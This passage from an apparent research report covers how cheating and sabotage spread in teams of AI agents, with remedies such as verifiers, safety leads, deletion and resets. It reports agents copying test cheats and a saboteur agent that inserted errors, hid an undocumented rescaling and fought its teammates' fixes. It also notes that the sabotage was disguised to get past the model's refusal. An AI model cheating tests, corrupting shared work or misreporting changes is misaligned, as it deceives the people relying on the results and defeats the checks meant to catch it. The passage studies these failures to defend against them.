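Suppose R is 3.4, the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems with well-justified cheats. A verifier that accepts 20% of cheats and 90% of honest work reduces R to 3.4 × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.76, so cheating dies out. If the verifier still accepts 20% of cheats but only 50% of honest work, R is 1.36 and cheating grows, because fewer honest solutions remain to dilute the cheats.

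The formula assumes that agents respond to cheats that get past review as they would to any others. That may be optimistic, because the best-disguised cheats are the most likely to get past a verifier and may also be the most likely to persuade the next agent. Hu and colleagues tested their verifiers with a planner and a coder, but not in their chains of agents.

The spread also depends on whether agents can still see rejected work. Vaid's software left rejected cheats in the record, where some agents still copied them. A verifier like the one in the formula stops rejected work from reaching the next agent.

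### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* neglected safety even though no member was deviant, and review did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, the researchers had dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager approve each piece of work, and in some versions told them to focus on the safety of the whole system. Neither these reviews nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety closed the gap between teams and lone agents.

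Putting one coder in charge of the finished program's safety, with authority to change any file, helped more. The manager could also write a safety specification and give it to all the coders before they started. On average across the five models, the safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, the specification by 15, and the two together by 32. A lone agent outperformed an ordinary team by 24 points.

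The two measures seem to work differently. Controlling for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it removes 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The lead apparently restores checks that the team would otherwise neglect, while the document makes coders more cautious in their own part of the work. On the news task, using both measures brought most models to within a few points of a lone agent, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

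These results provide little evidence about mood, and they do not show that a safety lead could contain a deviant teammate. If the lead had authority over every file, a deviant agent in that role would also be dangerous.

### When teammates act against a deviant

A small experiment in the blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* shows that danger. Six agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini studied random networks. The team had a coordinator, an auditor, an analyst and three simulation leads. In six of the eleven runs, one agent had secret instructions that presented five distortions of the data and the report as strict scientific standards. The experimenter disguised the sabotage this way because the model refused direct requests to commit fraud.

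When teammates noticed a distortion, they first objected and asked for a correction, but their next steps varied. In one run, the auditor found the problem by reading the saboteur's code, and the coordinator pressed for a correction six times. The saboteur kept refusing, so the analyst left out the saboteur's data and the team submitted an incomplete study. In another run, the coordinator wrote a program that restored the approved code whenever the saboteur changed it. The saboteur responded with a program that altered the other agents' results, and then tried to modify the coordinator's program.

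The saboteur did the most damage as the auditor. It used its authority to insert errors into its teammates' code, put them back each time the others removed them, and left the study with corrupted data. It also succeeded as the analyst, though less conspicuously. It rescaled every measurement without documenting the change. When the auditor objected, the saboteur documented the rescaling but left it in place, and the auditor approved the results.

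The experiment used one model, one task and few runs, so it can't show how common each response is. It does show that agents can openly resist a deviant without adopting its behaviour. When they gave in, they accepted a justification, much as Vaid's agents accepted a label. Felps and colleagues expect human teams to recover easily once they have corrected or excluded a bad member. Excluding this saboteur's data protected the results, but the team lost about a third of the study.

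### Remedies that only software allows

People can protect themselves from a colleague's mood by managing their own feelings. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist James Gross, people who watched film of an amputation in a detached, technical way felt less disgust than other viewers, while people who hid their disgust felt just as much. People can also confront the colleague or exclude him. For agents, warnings are a fairly close counterpart to confrontation, and quarantining data is a fairly close counterpart to exclusion. The nearest counterpart to managing one's feelings is steering with an emotion vector, but developers do this to an agent from outside.

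None of these remedies makes people forget what they learned. Jurors still remember what they heard after a judge tells them to disregard it. Labelling a cheat "rejected" has the same weakness, because other agents can still read it. Software could instead delete the entry before another agent sees it. If cheating spreads through examples, deletion should work better than any label, since an agent can't copy code it never sees. Vaid did not test this and names it as a question for future research. Deletion would not stop agents from coming up with cheats themselves, and it could remove useful evidence that a test is faulty.

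Developers can also reset an agent that has already seen the cheat. Results from Vaid's second problem suggest this removes most of the influence, even if the new agent receives its predecessor's notes.

Removing the deviant agent is less thorough, because its work and its effects on others can remain. In Hsing and colleagues' study, some of the cooperative agents' influence lasted after they were removed, and a bad influence could presumably persist in the same way. Developers can go further and replace the model the whole team runs on. This could help a great deal with a cheat like the one in Vaid's study, which Claude Opus 5.5 never copied. But they would have to test the new model on the specific cheat they want to prevent, because a model that resists one cheat may copy another.

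A reset may also have to cover many agents at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that any agents still infected could reinfect the rest of a network. Suppose 1,000 agents carry a self-spreading idea, and the number of carriers multiplies by 2.2 in each round of meetings while plenty of agents remain uninfected. Resetting 90% of the carriers leaves 100, and three rounds later there are more than 1,000 again. A partial reset only delays the spread unless developers also make the idea harder to catch, for example by adding a warning to every agent's system prompt.
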